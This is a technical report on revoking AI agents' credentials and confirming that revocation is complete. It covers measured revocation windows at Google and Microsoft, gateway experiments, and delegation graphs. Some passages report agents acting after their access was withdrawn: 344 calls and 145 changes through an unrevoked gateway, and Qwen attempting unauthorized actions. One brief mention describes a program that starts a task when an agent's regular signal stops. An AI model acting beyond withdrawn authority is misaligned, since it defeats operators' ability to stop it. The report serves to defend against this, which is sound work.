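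*Signed, Valid, and Unauthorized* (2026), a study of agent payments from cryptocurrency wallets, points out that a daily allowance over a seven-day mandate permits seven times the daily amount. People can easily miss this if the approval screen shows only the amount per day and they think they are approving a single sum. The study also describes a signed permit that lets anyone who holds it send up to 25 USDC, a digital currency tied to the dollar, to any address, forever. It recommends that every such permission have an absolute expiry.

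An expiry date takes effect even if everyone forgets about the mandate. But the firm has to choose the date in advance, and a date that suits a year's subscription leaves the operator waiting months for the mandate to expire if the agent's access is revoked early. A cap works immediately but allows any payment below it. If the firm sets the cap just above the current price, a forgotten subscription at the usual price still goes through every month, while a legitimate price rise makes the payment fail.

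Virtual cards solve more of the problem. A virtual card is a card number that a bank or payment company creates for an existing account, often with its own cap and closing date. Some providers can lock the number to a single merchant. If the firm creates one number for each subscription, it can close one without affecting payments to its other suppliers. The open numbers also list what the agent signed up for, which an ordinary card doesn't provide. The firm has to create the numbers before the agent starts buying, and it should ask the provider whether an account updater can give the merchant a replacement for a closed number.

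| Remedy | What it stops | What can still happen |
|---|---|---|
| Expiry date | All new payments after the date | Payments until then |
| Amount cap | Payments above the cap | Smaller payments, which can add up |
| Single-merchant virtual card | Charges by other merchants; closing it stops the chosen one | Collection of charges already approved |
| Bank's block on one merchant | New charges by that merchant | Charges under another name or account that the bank does not recognize |
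| Block on updates to one merchant | Delivery of the new card number | Charges to a number the merchant already has |

Having the bank block that one merchant is the best remedy when the firm used an ordinary card and wants to keep it. This is less dependable than closing a virtual card, because the bank has to recognize the merchant each time, and large sellers may charge through several companies or payment processors. None of the remedies settles what the firm owes, so whichever one it uses, the firm also needs to send a cancellation notice.

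### The purchasing agent's subscription

Suppose the firm's subscription costs $80 and renews on the 15th of each month. The operator revokes the agent's access at noon on Monday the 5th. That afternoon, worried that the agent has the card number, the operator asks the bank to cancel the card and send a new one.

On Wednesday the bank gives the new number to the account updater. The vendor checks for changes once a week and gets the new number on the 12th. On the 15th it charges $80 to the new card, which the operator may have received only a few days earlier. The operator suspects that the agent has found the new number and considers cancelling that card too, though the agent was not involved.

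If the vendor does not use an updater, the charge fails. The vendor's software tries again over the next few days and emails the customer about the problem. These emails go to the purchasing mailbox, which the agent used to read, so the firm may not learn of the unpaid bill until a debt collector calls. Charges from the firm's other suppliers also fail unless those suppliers have the new number.

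Starting with the vendor works better. The operator signs in to the vendor's website, cancels the subscription and saves the confirmation. If the agent created the account with a password that nobody else knows, the operator writes to the vendor from an address on the firm's own domain. The operator then asks the bank to refuse further charges from the vendor and not to give it any new card number. Replacing the card is still sensible, since the agent may have stored the number or entered it elsewhere. If the vendor charges $80 on the 15th anyway, the firm can dispute the charge with the cancellation as evidence.

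With a virtual card used only for this vendor, the operator could have closed the number on Monday afternoon without affecting anyone else, but it would still need to cancel the subscription. The vendor will probably send the cancellation confirmation to the purchasing mailbox, so someone at the firm has to start reading that mailbox.

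## Measuring how long revocation takes

Operators can look up the legal deadlines for stopping many bank payments. But issuers of keys and tokens rarely commit to how soon a revoked credential will stop working. Most of the evidence on how long this takes comes from outsiders who revoked their own credentials and kept trying to use them.

These tests measure the revocation window, which runs from the revocation at time t₀ to the last accepted request at time t₁:

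W = t₁ − t₀

The window can start when the operator clicks the button or when the issuer confirms the change. A one-second difference hardly matters in a 16-minute window but does in a 5-second one, so a careful tester records both times. The window ends when a service accepts the last request, so if it accepts that request at 12:09 and finishes carrying it out at 12:30, the window ends at 12:09.

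A service may refuse some requests during the window and accept later ones. One refusal therefore does not show that the credential is dead.

### Five parts of the total delay

The revocation window covers only the end of the delay that matters to the operator. Suppose that the purchasing agent starts sending duplicate orders at 09:00 on the day the firm cuts it off:

| Part of the delay | In the example | Can an outside test see it? |
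|---|---|---|
| Noticing | A buyer spots the duplicates at 11:20 | No |
| Deciding | The manager agrees to cut off the agent at 11:50 | No |
| Sending the command | The operator finds the right page and presses "revoke" at 12:00 | No |
| Propagation | All the mail provider's servers have the change by 12:01 | Yes |
| Leftover validity | The access token issued at 11:45 expires at 12:45 | Yes |

The agent could misuse the mailbox for three hours and 45 minutes, but an outside test would have measured only the last 45 minutes. The first three hours depended on how quickly people noticed and acted, which varies too much between firms for a test of the provider to measure. This can take much longer: after its malware infection, Context.ai took about a month just to notice the problem.

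The last two parts cannot always be summed. If the issuer can notify the service of a revocation, the token stops working when the notice arrives or when the token expires, whichever comes first. The window is longest when one of the issuer's servers has not yet received the change and so renews the token after the revocation. It can then last as long as the propagation delay plus a full token lifetime.

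An outside test cannot separate these parts unless the tester knows when the token expires. It also covers only new requests. Microsoft warns that someone co-editing a document may keep access after a policy change until they close the document, or for an hour if an address rule applies. A test that sends a fresh request every few seconds would report that access had ended even if that person could still edit.

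### A procedure for timing a revocation

The steps below extend the ones that Leon used for Google's keys:

1. Create a credential on a test account and wait until it works from every machine in the test. News of a new credential also takes time to spread, and a server that never had the key will refuse it for the wrong reason.
2. Create a second credential and leave it alone. If both fail at once, the service is down or is limiting the tester's requests.
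3. Send harmless requests with both credentials at a steady rate, from machines in several regions.
4. Revoke the first credential and record the time.
5. Log every reply, and keep sending for well after the last success.
6. Repeat with a new credential, on different days and at different hours.
7. Report the median window, the longest window, the number of trials and the request rate.

The median window shows how long access typically lasts after revocation, but an operator dealing with a hostile agent needs to know the longest window. That is harder to measure because a test can miss a request that would have succeeded late, but is unlikely to record a success that didn't happen. Measured windows therefore tend to be too short.

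The gap between requests limits how precisely a tester can measure revocation time. Suppose a tester sends a request every 10 seconds and the service stops accepting the credential after 31 seconds. The request at 30 seconds succeeds and the one at 40 seconds fails. The true time is between the two, and the reported result depends on which one the tester records.

Shortly before a revoked credential stops working everywhere, only a few servers may still accept it. If those servers handle 1 percent of requests, a tester who sends four requests a second makes 240 attempts in a minute and has a 9 percent chance of seeing no success (0.99²⁴⁰). A tester who sends one request every 10 seconds makes only six attempts in that minute and has a 94 percent chance of seeing none, so they will probably conclude too early that the credential has stopped working. However, the service may start refusing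 requests if a tester sends too many.

A test that stops at the first refusal can greatly underestimate how long revocation takes if some servers start refusing the key before others. In the most permissive first minute that Leon reported for the main test, Google accepted 79 percent of requests made with a deleted key. At that rate, a tester would get a refusal after about five requests on average and stop many minutes too early.

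The measured revocation time may depend on where the tester is. A provider sends requests from different places to different servers, and the revocation may reach those servers at different times. A tester in one city tests only the servers that handle that city's traffic.

If revocation trials are independent and run under the same conditions, the chance that the next one will take longer than all n earlier ones is 1/(n + 1). That is 1 in 4 after three trials, 1 in 11 after ten and 1 in 20 after nineteen. Trials run on the same two days are less independent than this assumes, because the provider's systems may have been unusually busy or quiet throughout.

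### Google's API keys

Leon, a researcher at the security company Aikido, published the test of Google's keys in May 2026. He ran ten trials over two days from a home internet connection on the US East Coast. In each, he created a key, deleted it, and sent three to five requests a second until none had succeeded for several minutes. In a median trial, he would have sent nearly 4,000 requests before the last one that worked.

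Deleted Google API keys kept working for nearly 8 minutes in the shortest trial and nearly 23 in the longest, with a median of about 16. The share of requests that succeeded did not fall steadily. One minute after deletion, it was 79 percent in one trial and 5 percent in another. Leon told The Register that in some minutes more than 90 percent of requests still worked, while in others fewer than 1 percent did (Johnson, 2026, *Threat hunters find Google API keys still usable 23 minutes after deletion*).

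That pattern fits a network in which some servers have received the change and others haven't, and each request may reach either kind. It also means a thief who is refused has good reason to try again. Leon limited his request rate out of consideration for Google's systems and cannot say whether a faster test would have found longer windows.

He then rented machines in three of Google's cloud regions, deleted one key at a time and sent requests from all three at once, in five trials:

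| Location of the test machine | Accepted in the first minute, trial 1 | Median share accepted over the whole window |
|---|---|---|
| Eastern US | 82% | About 49% |
| Western Europe | 60% | About 49% |
| Southeast Asia | 32% | 22% |

The machine in Asia had the lowest share throughout, although one might expect a deletion to reach distant places last. Leon has no firm explanation. Google may route requests from Singapore to servers elsewhere, so the table shows how the result depends on the tester's location, not which servers are slow.

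The delay seems to depend on the type of credential rather than the service it opens. Keys for Gemini took about as long to stop working as keys for Google's maps and its database service. But a newer kind of Gemini key stopped working about 1 minute after deletion, and the keys of Google's service accounts after about 5 seconds. Leon doesn't give the number of trials for these two figures, so they are rougher. In a test by Eduard Agavriloae that Leon cites, deleted AWS access keys kept working for about 4 seconds, long enough to create new credentials with them.

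*This Key Will Self-Destruct* (Honea, 2026) proposes that every leaked credential be dead or dying within sixty seconds of its discovery. That minute has to cover the decision to revoke and the command as well as the propagation. Google's service account keys would leave 55 seconds for the decision and the command. The newer Gemini keys would leave no time for either, and the ordinary keys take many times longer than the target allows.

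Google at first closed Leon's report as "won't fix". As Leon understood it, Google considered the delay a known property of the system, not a security problem. That view has some support, since Google's documentation describes its identity system as eventually consistent. But the documentation did not describe this behavior for API keys. The deletion screen said that a deleted key could no longer make requests, so an operator who believed it had no reason to keep watching for another 23 minutes.

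On May 22, 2026, Google reopened the report and labeled it P0, its highest priority. Neither Google nor Leon appears to have published a fix or a new measurement since. Google (2026) announced that from June 19 the Gemini service would no longer accept keys without restrictions on what they can open. Google's Gemini documentation then said the service would reject all standard keys in September 2026 in favor of "auth keys", apparently the newer kind that Leon timed at about a minute. This would take the slow keys out of use for Gemini, but it would not reduce how long a standard key for maps or a database keeps working after it is revoked.

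Leon advises owners to allow 30 minutes for a deleted Google key to stop working, which is longer than the longest window he saw, and to watch the console's record of requests during that time. A successful request with the deleted key means somebody is still using it. The extra margin is sensible but has no firm basis, since after ten trials there is about a 1 in 11 chance that the next window will be longer than any so far.

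The delay also undermines the common precaution of giving an agent a new key for each task and deleting it when the task ends. If a task takes five minutes, a Google key created for it can work for 28 minutes.

### Microsoft Entra

Microsoft Entra's self-contained tokens ordinarily work until they expire, and on average about half of a token's lifetime remains when access is revoked. For some services, Entra's continuous access evaluation system sends a notice when an account changes. Tests of those services measure how quickly the notices arrive and take effect.

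In September 2026 Insinuator published such a test by the security company ERNW. It covered four services: Exchange Online (mail), SharePoint Online (files), Teams, and Microsoft Graph, through which programs reach data across Microsoft's products. The testers triggered eight kinds of event, such as disabling the account, resetting its password or revoking its refresh tokens. They sent a request every 10 seconds until the service refused one, and ran each combination of service and event three times, for a total of 96 runs.

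| What the testers timed | Time until a refusal |
|---|---|
| SharePoint Online and Teams, most events | 10 to 40 seconds |
| Exchange Online, most events | Often up to 5 minutes |
| Microsoft Graph, the same event repeated | A few seconds to several minutes |
| High-risk warning, any service | Often 2 to 5 minutes |
| Move to a forbidden network location, any service | 0 seconds in every run |

Exchange was slow to cut off access even after a password reset or an administrator's explicit order to revoke it. This result matters most for an operator whose agent works in the firm's mailbox.

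The high-risk warnings took longest because Entra has to detect from the account's behavior that something is wrong before it can notify the services. These are the only runs in which an outside test measures part of the delay before the command to revoke access.

According to Microsoft's documentation, revocation is meant to take effect in near real time, but propagation may take up to 15 minutes. The longest times in the test were about a third of that, which is consistent with Microsoft's figure but doesn't confirm it as a maximum. If one revocation in a hundred took much longer than five minutes, the 84 runs that didn't involve network location would still have had a 43 percent chance of missing every such case, assuming each run was equally likely to catch one. The test also stopped at the first refusal. If the servers behind Exchange or Graph give inconsistent results for a while, as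 Google's do, some tokens may have worked again a few seconds after the testers stopped. That inconsistency might also explain part of the scatter in the Graph times, though the testers did not look into it. Insinuator presents the times as indications of typical behavior, not precise values.

Restoring access also takes time, which can distort repeated tests on the same account. Microsoft says that after an administrator re-enables a disabled account, SharePoint and Teams typically take 15 minutes to recognize the change and Exchange takes 35 to 40 minutes. A tester who starts the next run too soon may find the account still blocked and record a revocation time of zero.

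### Why the network rule is instant

Microsoft's description suggests that the zero for network location measures a check inside the service. The service already has a copy of the list of permitted addresses and sees the address each request comes from, so it can refuse a request without waiting for a notice. This is a simpler explanation than Insinuator's, which takes the zero as a sign that the system of notices works.

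An operator who uses the rule to cut off an agent may get a very different result, because the agent normally works from a permitted address and nothing triggers a refusal. Taking that address off the list means changing the policy, and Microsoft says that changes to policies and group membership can take up to a day to reach the services. It has reduced this to two hours for some policy updates. Removing the agent's account from the group that gives it access can also take up to a day to take effect. In urgent cases, Microsoft advises also revoking the user's sessions, which sends the faster kind of notice.

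The rule does help against a thief who copies the agent's token and uses it from somewhere else.

### Services that receive no notice

The times above apply only to services that take part. To find out how many do, the testers requested tokens for Microsoft's own services and indicated each time that their program could handle notices. Tokens for services that support notices have a matching mark. The testers got tokens for 780 services, but 40 of the tokens were encrypted and unreadable. Of the other 740, 33 (about 4.5 percent) had the mark.

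That share makes coverage look worse than it is for ordinary office work, because it gives an obscure internal service the same weight as Exchange. The gaps are more worrying for agents that manage cloud systems. Azure Resource Manager, which programs use to create and delete servers in Microsoft's cloud, showed no support, and neither did the services that store secrets and data there. If an operator disables the account of an agent working in Azure, its tokens for these services may keep working for up to 90 minutes.

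Even where a service supports notices, a token responds to them only if the program requesting it asks for that kind of token. Insinuator found that Microsoft's own programs often didn't. An agent's mailbox token could therefore keep working for a few minutes or more than an hour after revocation, depending on what the agent's platform requested, and the operator may not know which. An administrator can check Entra's sign-in log, which records the kind of token used for each sign-in. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Entra ID Continuous Access Evaluation and Microsoft 365* (2026) checked the log for one small organization and found that tokens that respond to notices were used over 30 days for SharePoint, the Microsoft 365 admin center and the Microsoft 365 Apps portal.

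Unmarked tokens sometimes stop working before they expire. According to Insinuator, Fabian Bader found in an earlier test of Microsoft Graph that the service sometimes also refused these tokens after an administrator had deleted or disabled the account. He ran each case only once, so the finding needs more testing before anyone relies on it.

### From minutes to actions

A window of 16 minutes may be harmless or disastrous, depending on how fast the agent works. The number of stale actions, those that a service accepts after the revocation, is roughly

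N = r × W × a

where r is the number of requests per second, W is the window in seconds and a is the average share of requests accepted during the window.

Take an agent that makes 2 calls a second with a deleted Google key. In 16 minutes it makes 2 × 960 = 1,920 attempts. Leon's regional test suggests two values for the share accepted. At 22 percent, the share for the machine in Asia, about 420 calls succeed. At 49 percent, the share for the US and Europe, about 940 do. The same sum for other credentials, with the agent still making 2 calls a second:

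| Credential | Window | Share accepted | Stale calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google API key, median window | 16 minutes | 22% | About 420 |
| Google API key, median window | 16 minutes | 49% | About 940 |
| Google API key, longest window | 23 minutes | 49% | About 1,350 |
| Newer Gemini key | 1 minute | At most 100% | At most 120 |
| Google service account key | 5 seconds | At most 100% | At most 10 |
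| 60-minute self-contained token without notices | 30 minutes on average | 100% | 3,600 |

The last row shows that an ordinary access token, working as designed, can allow more stale calls than the Google keys that caused the alarm. The Google keys looked worse because their owners expected deletion to take effect immediately.

Two calls a second is fast for one agent, which usually has to wait for its model between steps, but realistic for several sub-agents working in parallel or a script the agent has written. An agent that makes one call every 10 seconds would attempt only 96 calls in 16 minutes, and between 21 and 47 of them would succeed.

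The formula assumes a constant request rate. It also counts every refused call as an action prevented, but many programs try again. At a 22 percent acceptance rate, an agent that retries every refusal needs about 455 attempts to complete 100 actions, which takes less than four minutes. The refusals delay those actions but don't prevent any of them.

Partial acceptance offers even less protection against a single harmful call. If each attempt has an independent 22 percent chance of reaching an outdated server, ten attempts have a 92 percent chance of at least one success, and at 2 calls a second they take five seconds. If the provider keeps routing a program's calls to the same server, the attempts may all succeed or all fail. One success is enough if the call creates a new key, since the old key's revocation window doesn't apply to the new one.

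Calls also differ in cost. Johnson reports that thieves using stolen Google keys ran up five-figure bills for developers within minutes, mostly through Gemini's image and video models. Google refunded $154,000 in the three cases that The Register raised. These losses came from stolen keys in general, not specifically from calls made after a key was deleted, but they show how much a few minutes of expensive calls can cost. For a purchasing agent, one accepted order may matter more than a thousand price checks, so an operator should do the sum separately for calls that only read and calls that spend or delete.

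### Credentials that nobody seems to have timed

Published measurements of revocation time cover a small part of what an agent may hold. At least rough figures exist for Google's three types of key, AWS access keys and Entra's tokens at four services, but not for the other 29 Microsoft services that support notices.

There seem to be no independent public tests of how long revocation takes for many other credentials that agents commonly use, including GitHub access tokens, the OAuth grants that let agents read Google mailboxes, the tokens that MCP servers accept, and the API keys of AI companies such as Anthropic. For changes to roles and policies, as opposed to deleted keys, AWS says only that the delay can be "several seconds or longer" and gives no upper limit. AP2 has no standard way to withdraw payment mandates, so there is no delay to measure yet.

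A firm can fill some of these gaps by running the test itself, which needs only a spare account, a short script and an afternoon. The result would apply to the firm's own region and settings, so it may be more useful than Leon's figures.

This method works poorly for scheduled jobs and subscriptions. If a nightly job runs at 02:00, a tester who revokes its permission at noon will not see the result until then. A monthly charge takes up to a month to test, and an annual one up to a year. An operator can get an answer sooner by checking whether the schedule or payment mandate still exists.

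## How to know that revocation is complete

When the operator withdraws the purchasing agent's access to the mailbox, the mail provider's success message confirms a change in the provider's records. The operator still needs to know whether the old access can cause anything to happen, such as another order to a supplier. Sending test requests until they fail, as Leon did with Google's keys, partly answers this for one credential at one service. It cannot find a message the agent left in a queue or a server the tester doesn't know about.

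Liu and colleagues point to a draft standard, Global Token Revocation, under which an issuer can accept a revocation request and later send a separate notice that it has finished. The notice covers the issuer's own tokens and logins, but not the other servers that check an agent's requests or the work those requests started.

### Six stages from the issuer's record to the last effect

Liu and colleagues study agents whose requests pass through gateways, each with its own copy of the permissions. When the issuer withdraws a permission, it sends a message to a receiver, which stores the message and passes it on to its gateways. The researchers number the stages C0 to C5:

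| Stage | What has happened | Where the evidence comes from |
|---|---|---|
| C0 | The issuer has recorded the revocation | The issuer |
| C1 | A message about it is in the outgoing queue | The issuer |
| C2 | The receiver has acknowledged the message | The issuer's delivery record |
| C3 | The receiver has checked and stored the message | The receiver |
| C4 | Every gateway has begun refusing the old permission and has returned a receipt | Each gateway |
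| C5 | No action that relied on the permission has taken effect during a set period | The systems where effects would appear |

They call a revocation complete only if C0 holds and C4 and C5 hold for every gateway that might accept the permission. C1 to C3 help an engineer find where a message got stuck, but they don't determine whether the revocation is complete.

The researchers prove that evidence from C0 to C3 alone isn't enough to determine whether revocation is complete. Two revocations can have identical records up to C3 but different outcomes. In one, every gateway refuses the agent's calls. In the other, the link between the receiver and one gateway has failed, so that gateway still has the old permission and lets a call through. A program that sees only the first four stages must give the same answer for both, and either answer will be wrong for one of them. However well it is written,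 the program also needs evidence from the gateways and the effects, or some guarantee about how gateways behave when messages fail to reach them.

Receipts from all the gateways don't prove that no calls went through after revocation. A gateway that starts refusing calls at 12:05 can return an accurate receipt even though it let an order through at 12:03. C5 therefore relies on the records of the file store, database or other system where the effect would appear. Liu and colleagues built a monitoring program that keeps such a violation on record even if every receipt arrives later.

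They then compared three rules on eight constructed cases, and revocation was complete in only one. A rule that treated C3 as completion wrongly counted the other seven as complete, and a rule that treated C4 as completion wrongly counted five. The third rule, their full test, made no mistakes. Since they wrote both the cases and the monitor, the comparison illustrates the logic but gives no error rate for real systems.

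### A stored revocation that went no further

In the gateway experiment from the first section, 112 of 225 calls got through after a receiver had stored the revocation without passing it on. The experiment ran on 16 machines in one AWS region. These included the gateways and receivers, a file service and a database service that carried out the agent's calls, and Keycloak, an open-source login server that acted as the issuer.

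Each round had three phases. In normal operation, both receivers passed the revocation on, and the gateways refused all 225 calls. In the fault phase, a network rule blocked only the traffic from one receiver to its four gateways, and the 112 calls that got through created 56 files and 56 database rows. The researchers then lifted the block, the four gateways received the revocation, and all 225 calls failed again. This last phase shows that the gateways could refuse calls and that only the blocked link had kept them from doing so.

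The researchers ran 30 rounds, then repeated all 30 on a second set of 16 machines. Every round gave the same counts because the layout had fixed them in advance.

Fetching revocations from Keycloak would not recover the stuck message. In a separate test, a receiver successfully fetched revocations instead of waiting for Keycloak to send them. But Keycloak returns only messages it has not marked as delivered, and it had already marked the stuck one. A repair therefore has to start from a missing gateway receipt or from another copy of the revocation.

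The 225 calls came from a fixed list, so they couldn't show how an agent reacts to a refusal. To test that, Liu and colleagues used an unmodified agent from MCPMark, a public set of tasks for agents that work through MCP. The agent ran on gpt-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model. They gave it ten file and database tasks, ran each task twice per condition, and revoked the agent's access just after its first tool call.

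| | Revocation reached the gateways | Revocation stored but not passed on |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in which the agent made further calls | 17 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
| Further calls | 31, all refused | 344, all allowed |
| Changes to files or the database | 0 | 145 |

Agents that met a refusal made about two more calls each and then gave up, while the others made about nineteen. Two of the 18 runs with further calls changed nothing, so an open path didn't always lead to a stale action. The agent completed only four tasks correctly across all 60 runs, including 20 without any revocation. Many of the 145 changes were therefore presumably steps in failed attempts, but an incorrect change to a database is hardly better than a correct one.

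When the researchers replaced the gateways' checking software with Open Policy Agent, a widely used permission checker, 112 calls again got through. That test ran on a single machine. The researchers also list as limits that they used an experimental feature of one Keycloak version, wrote the connecting software themselves and tested only one kind of fault.

The verdict also covers only the gateways, calls and period that someone specified beforehand. If the firm has a ninth gateway that nobody listed, the monitor can report that revocation is complete while that gateway still lets calls through. Leaving out the gateway is the same mistake as forgetting the copy of the cloud key in the nightly script.

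### When nothing more can rest on the old permission

A long-running agent leaves work with several providers, few of which have gateways that the operator can list. Zhu and Wang therefore define complete revocation differently. They call the original source of permission, such as an operator's grant, a root. After a root is withdrawn, it reaches "authorization quiescence" when no service covered by the check can accept another protected action that relies on it, and the services have accounted for every such action they accepted before they began refusing them. Work that has a different permission may continue.

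In the first section's example from Zhu and Wang, a queued message and a reservation remained after the controller had cancelled the task, revoked the agent's token and seen the agent's process exit. All three confirmations were accurate, but none covered the queue or the reservation. The controller also needs evidence from the queue that the message is gone or blocked, and confirmation from the outside provider that it will refuse to complete the reservation.

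Zhu and Wang propose a procedure for collecting that evidence:

1. The issuer retires the permission's version number and stops issuing anything under it. At the same moment it fixes the list of services that must report and the list of messages still in transit.
2. Each service installs a fence, a rule that refuses any action under the retired version.
3. Each service looks for leftover work and ends it, blocks it, records that it took effect before the fence, or moves it to another valid permission.
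4. Each service signs a report, and a separate program checks the reports against one another.

A service may accept an action between the first two steps. Zhu and Wang allow this if the service produces a receipt showing that the action came before its fence. A certificate of quiescence can therefore cover a revocation that let several stale actions through. It guarantees that no more will follow and that the operator can see the ones that happened.

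In the last step, the checking program matches every message sent under the old permission with one recorded outcome: accepted, refused or expired. This is necessary because providers' reports can all be accurate when made and still miss work passing between providers. For example, one provider may report that it has nothing to send, then send a message. The next provider may report that it has received nothing just before that message arrives. The program compares individual messages instead of totals because one lost message and one duplicate would leave the totals equal.

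A search for leftover work can also miss a task that the shutdown will start. *Safe AI Evaluation* (2026) describes a program that begins a task when it stops receiving a regular signal from the agent. The operator has to disable that program before stopping the agent. If the agent's service must continue, a trusted replacement has to take over first.

### Stopped, not stopped, or cannot tell

Zhu and Wang's checking program returns one of three results. It returns "not stopped" as soon as it finds one piece of live work, even if other services have yet to report. If it has found no live work but a report is missing, out of date or contradictory, it returns "cannot tell". It returns "stopped" only when every listed service has reported and everything matches. Waiting alone never changes either of the other results to "stopped".

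An operator cannot confirm that revocation is complete if the provider offers no way to list its unfinished work, block it, get a final result or make it expire. The provider might have nothing left to do, or it might have a delayed callback that will place an order on Friday. Everything the operator can observe today is the same in both cases, so no checker can tell them apart. "Cannot tell" is the only answer that is never false, and the provider has to add a control before a checker can reliably give a definite one.

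A guaranteed expiry may be the simplest safeguard to add for confirming that revocation is complete. If a provider promises to drop unfinished work after 24 hours, the operator can assume a day later that the work is gone, allowing a little extra time for differences between clocks.

*When Does Authorization End?* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) adds a second requirement, that the provider's controls must be able to remove every path to a forbidden effect without stopping the required work. A provider that can only close a customer's whole account can stop an agent, but it fails this requirement if the account also runs the customer's website.

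The evidence that Zhu and Wang ask for depends on what the agent left behind:

| Left behind | Evidence that it has stopped | What leaves the operator unable to tell |
|---|---|---|
| Task given to another agent | A final result or a block, plus a list of anything that agent passed on | No list of subtasks |
| Token | The issuer's confirmation, a known limit on propagation, and the end of every derived credential | An unknown derived credential, or a server that bypasses the check |
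| Queued message or schedule | Refusal of new work under the old permission, and an outcome for every accepted message | A forgotten trigger, or a worker that doesn't check the permission |
| Reservation or payment | Refusal to complete it, or a final outcome | An unclear outcome, or another way to complete it |

For the purchasing agent, it is easy to confirm that mailbox access has stopped. The provider states how long its tokens last, so access has stopped once the operator has ended the grant and the last token has expired. A payment mandate under AP2 can be much harder to check. If it has no expiry date and the wallet offers no way to look up its status, the operator may never be able to tell whether the agent can still use it, unless the agent's platform confirms that it has destroyed the agent's private key.

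An operator who can't tell whether revocation is complete can still limit the damage, for example by asking the bank to block a payee. Zhu and Wang leave that choice to the operator's policy, provided nobody records the result as "stopped". Their approach is cautious enough that one provider that stays offline can prevent the certificate from ever being issued. A large company might accept that for its payment systems, but a small firm with dozens of suppliers would rarely get a certificate.

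If a supplier takes orders by email, a firm can remain bound by its agent's orders until the supplier hears that the agent's authority has ended. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes that each business run software that refuses an agent's requests once a revocation arrives. A shared record would show when the revocation reached each business and what the business then refused. The firm could use it to prove when a supplier's reliance on the agent's authority ended, and the contract between them would divide any loss from before that time. Small suppliers probably won't install such software soon, but a supplier's dated reply to an email notice of revocation gives the firm some of the same proof.

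### Work that several people authorized

Suppose the firm also runs a warehouse agent, and both it and the purchasing agent have given a delivery-booking helper permission to act for them. The helper has passed its permission on to an agent at the carrier, which is another company. The operator now withdraws the permission that the purchasing agent gave the helper.

One approach is to cut off everything below that grant. The helper and the carrier's agent then lose access, and the warehouse can no longer book deliveries although nobody withdrew its permission. *VERA* (Liu, Yu and Jiang, 2026) describes this over-revocation and the opposite error. If the purchasing agent alone had authorized the helper, the carrier's agent ought to lose access too. A system that follows grants only through the firm's own records would stop at the helper and leave the carrier's agent with access.

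Their rule treats grants as arrows that start from trusted sources, such as the firm's managers. When someone withdraws a grant, an agent loses its permission only if no unbroken chain of arrows still leads to it:

agents that lose permission = R(G) − R(G without e)

Here G is the whole map of grants, e is the withdrawn grant, and R is the set of agents that a chain of grants can reach. In the example, the helper and the carrier's agent keep their permission through the warehouse agent.

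When a firm withdraws several grants, the system must calculate their combined effect. If the firm withdraws both grants to the helper, checking each withdrawal separately would show that nobody loses access, because the other grant still stands. The system would then leave the helper running without permission. In randomly generated networks, checking withdrawals separately missed at least one agent in about 21 percent of roughly 40,000 sampled sets of two to four withdrawals.

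Liu, Yu and Jiang replayed 25 small workflows built with LangGraph, one of the frameworks in Khan's tests, and withdrew one grant at a time. In the 320 withdrawals where a shared agent still had permission from a second source, their rule always kept the agent working, while cutting off everything below the withdrawn grant always stopped it. Following grants only within one company gave the right result in 49 percent of 1,960 withdrawals and failed in all 880 where the loss of permission crossed a company boundary.

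The researchers also used their rule to define the right answer, so the perfect score is less impressive than it looks. The test does show that records from an ordinary framework contain enough information to apply the rule. It also shows that sharing is common in workflows of this kind, since 13 of the 25 had an agent with more than one source, though the researchers wrote those workflows themselves. They also examined 28 public LangGraph applications and found shared steps in 31 of 47 diagrams, but those diagrams show the order in which steps run, which may differ from who authorized whom.

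VERA also lets a service check the result of a revocation without asking a central authority. The service receives a list of the agents that lost permission and, for each agent that kept it, a chain of signed grants. For each agent that loses permission, its operator must have signed a full list of the grants the agent had accepted, so whoever orders the revocation can't leave out a grant that would have let the agent keep its permission. The check took about half a second for 2,000 agents. It works only if operators sign truthful lists and news of the revocation has reached the service.

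VERA assumes that any one source of permission is enough, but some work needs two approvals at once. If both the finance and purchasing departments must sign a payment, for example, withdrawing either approval should stop it. Zhu and Wang handle both cases by recording every combination of permissions that would be sufficient for a piece of work, and which combination the work is using. When a permission in use ends, the service has to switch the work to another combination that is still valid, without changing the task or its limits.

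All of this requires a history of grants. Choi and colleagues showed that a list of current permissions can't replace it. An organization could keep a shorter record by allowing each agent only one source of permission at a time, but the helper would then stop whenever that source withdrew permission, even if the warehouse still needed the helper.

Choi and colleagues also tested whether a language model can keep the record. Two models, Qwen and Gemma, updated their own notes as grants and revocations arrived, then answered 96 pairs of questions. The two questions in each pair had opposite correct answers. Working from their notes, Qwen got both answers right in 57 pairs and Gemma in 61. With an exact record in place of the notes, Qwen got 94 pairs right and Gemma 88. The exact record would have fitted within the space allowed for the notes.

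In a separate experiment, a program that held the exact record stood between Qwen and its actions. When the program could only advise, Qwen attempted eight unauthorized actions in 128 episodes, and all eight went ahead. When the program could refuse actions, Qwen again attempted eight in another 128 episodes, but none went ahead.

### How far the tests reach

The four main studies here are from August to October 2026, and the people who proposed each method also tested it. The studies are also not fully independent of one another, since Lifei Liu and Haoran Yu worked on both the gateway experiments and VERA.

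The gateway experiments come closest to a working deployment, with a real login server, file store and database. Zhu and Wang ran 17 constructed cases on local software, without contacting any outside provider. A second program, which they wrote separately, agreed with all 17 results and rejected 44 deliberately falsified records. Their proof that the procedure never wrongly returns "stopped" depends on a complete list of services and truthful reports from each. These would be the hardest conditions for a firm to meet with its bank, its mail provider and a software vendor. None of the studies tested its method across independent companies.

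The arguments about what a confirmation cannot show need less experimental support. Each relies on two situations that look identical from outside, so a reader can check it without running anything. The remedies are less certain because they depend on receipts that most services don't issue today.

An operator can still use the idea behind stage C5 by checking the places where the agent's effects would appear. After cutting off the purchasing agent, the operator can read the mailbox's sent messages, the cloud provider's log and the card's pending charges for the hours since noon. These records don't depend on the agent's platform, so they can show an order that the platform failed to stop. A message still waiting in a queue won't appear in them.

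## Credentials designed to stop working sooner

An operator has less to check after a revocation if the agent's credentials would soon have stopped working anyway. When an agent holds only a five-minute token, its access ends within about five minutes even if no service is notified of the revocation. Issuers can shorten the wait in several ways, but each adds traffic, increases dependence on the issuer, or raises the risk of cutting off agents that did nothing wrong.

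### Short lifetimes

If a self-contained token lasts 5 minutes instead of 60, it can keep working for at most 5 minutes after a revocation, and the services that accept it don't have to change anything.

The issuer pays for this with more renewals. If N agents each hold one token that lasts L seconds and renew it at expiry, the issuer receives N/L requests a second. For one million agents:

- 60-minute tokens: 1,000,000 / 3,600 ≈ 278 renewals a second
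- 5-minute tokens: 1,000,000 / 300 ≈ 3,333 renewals a second

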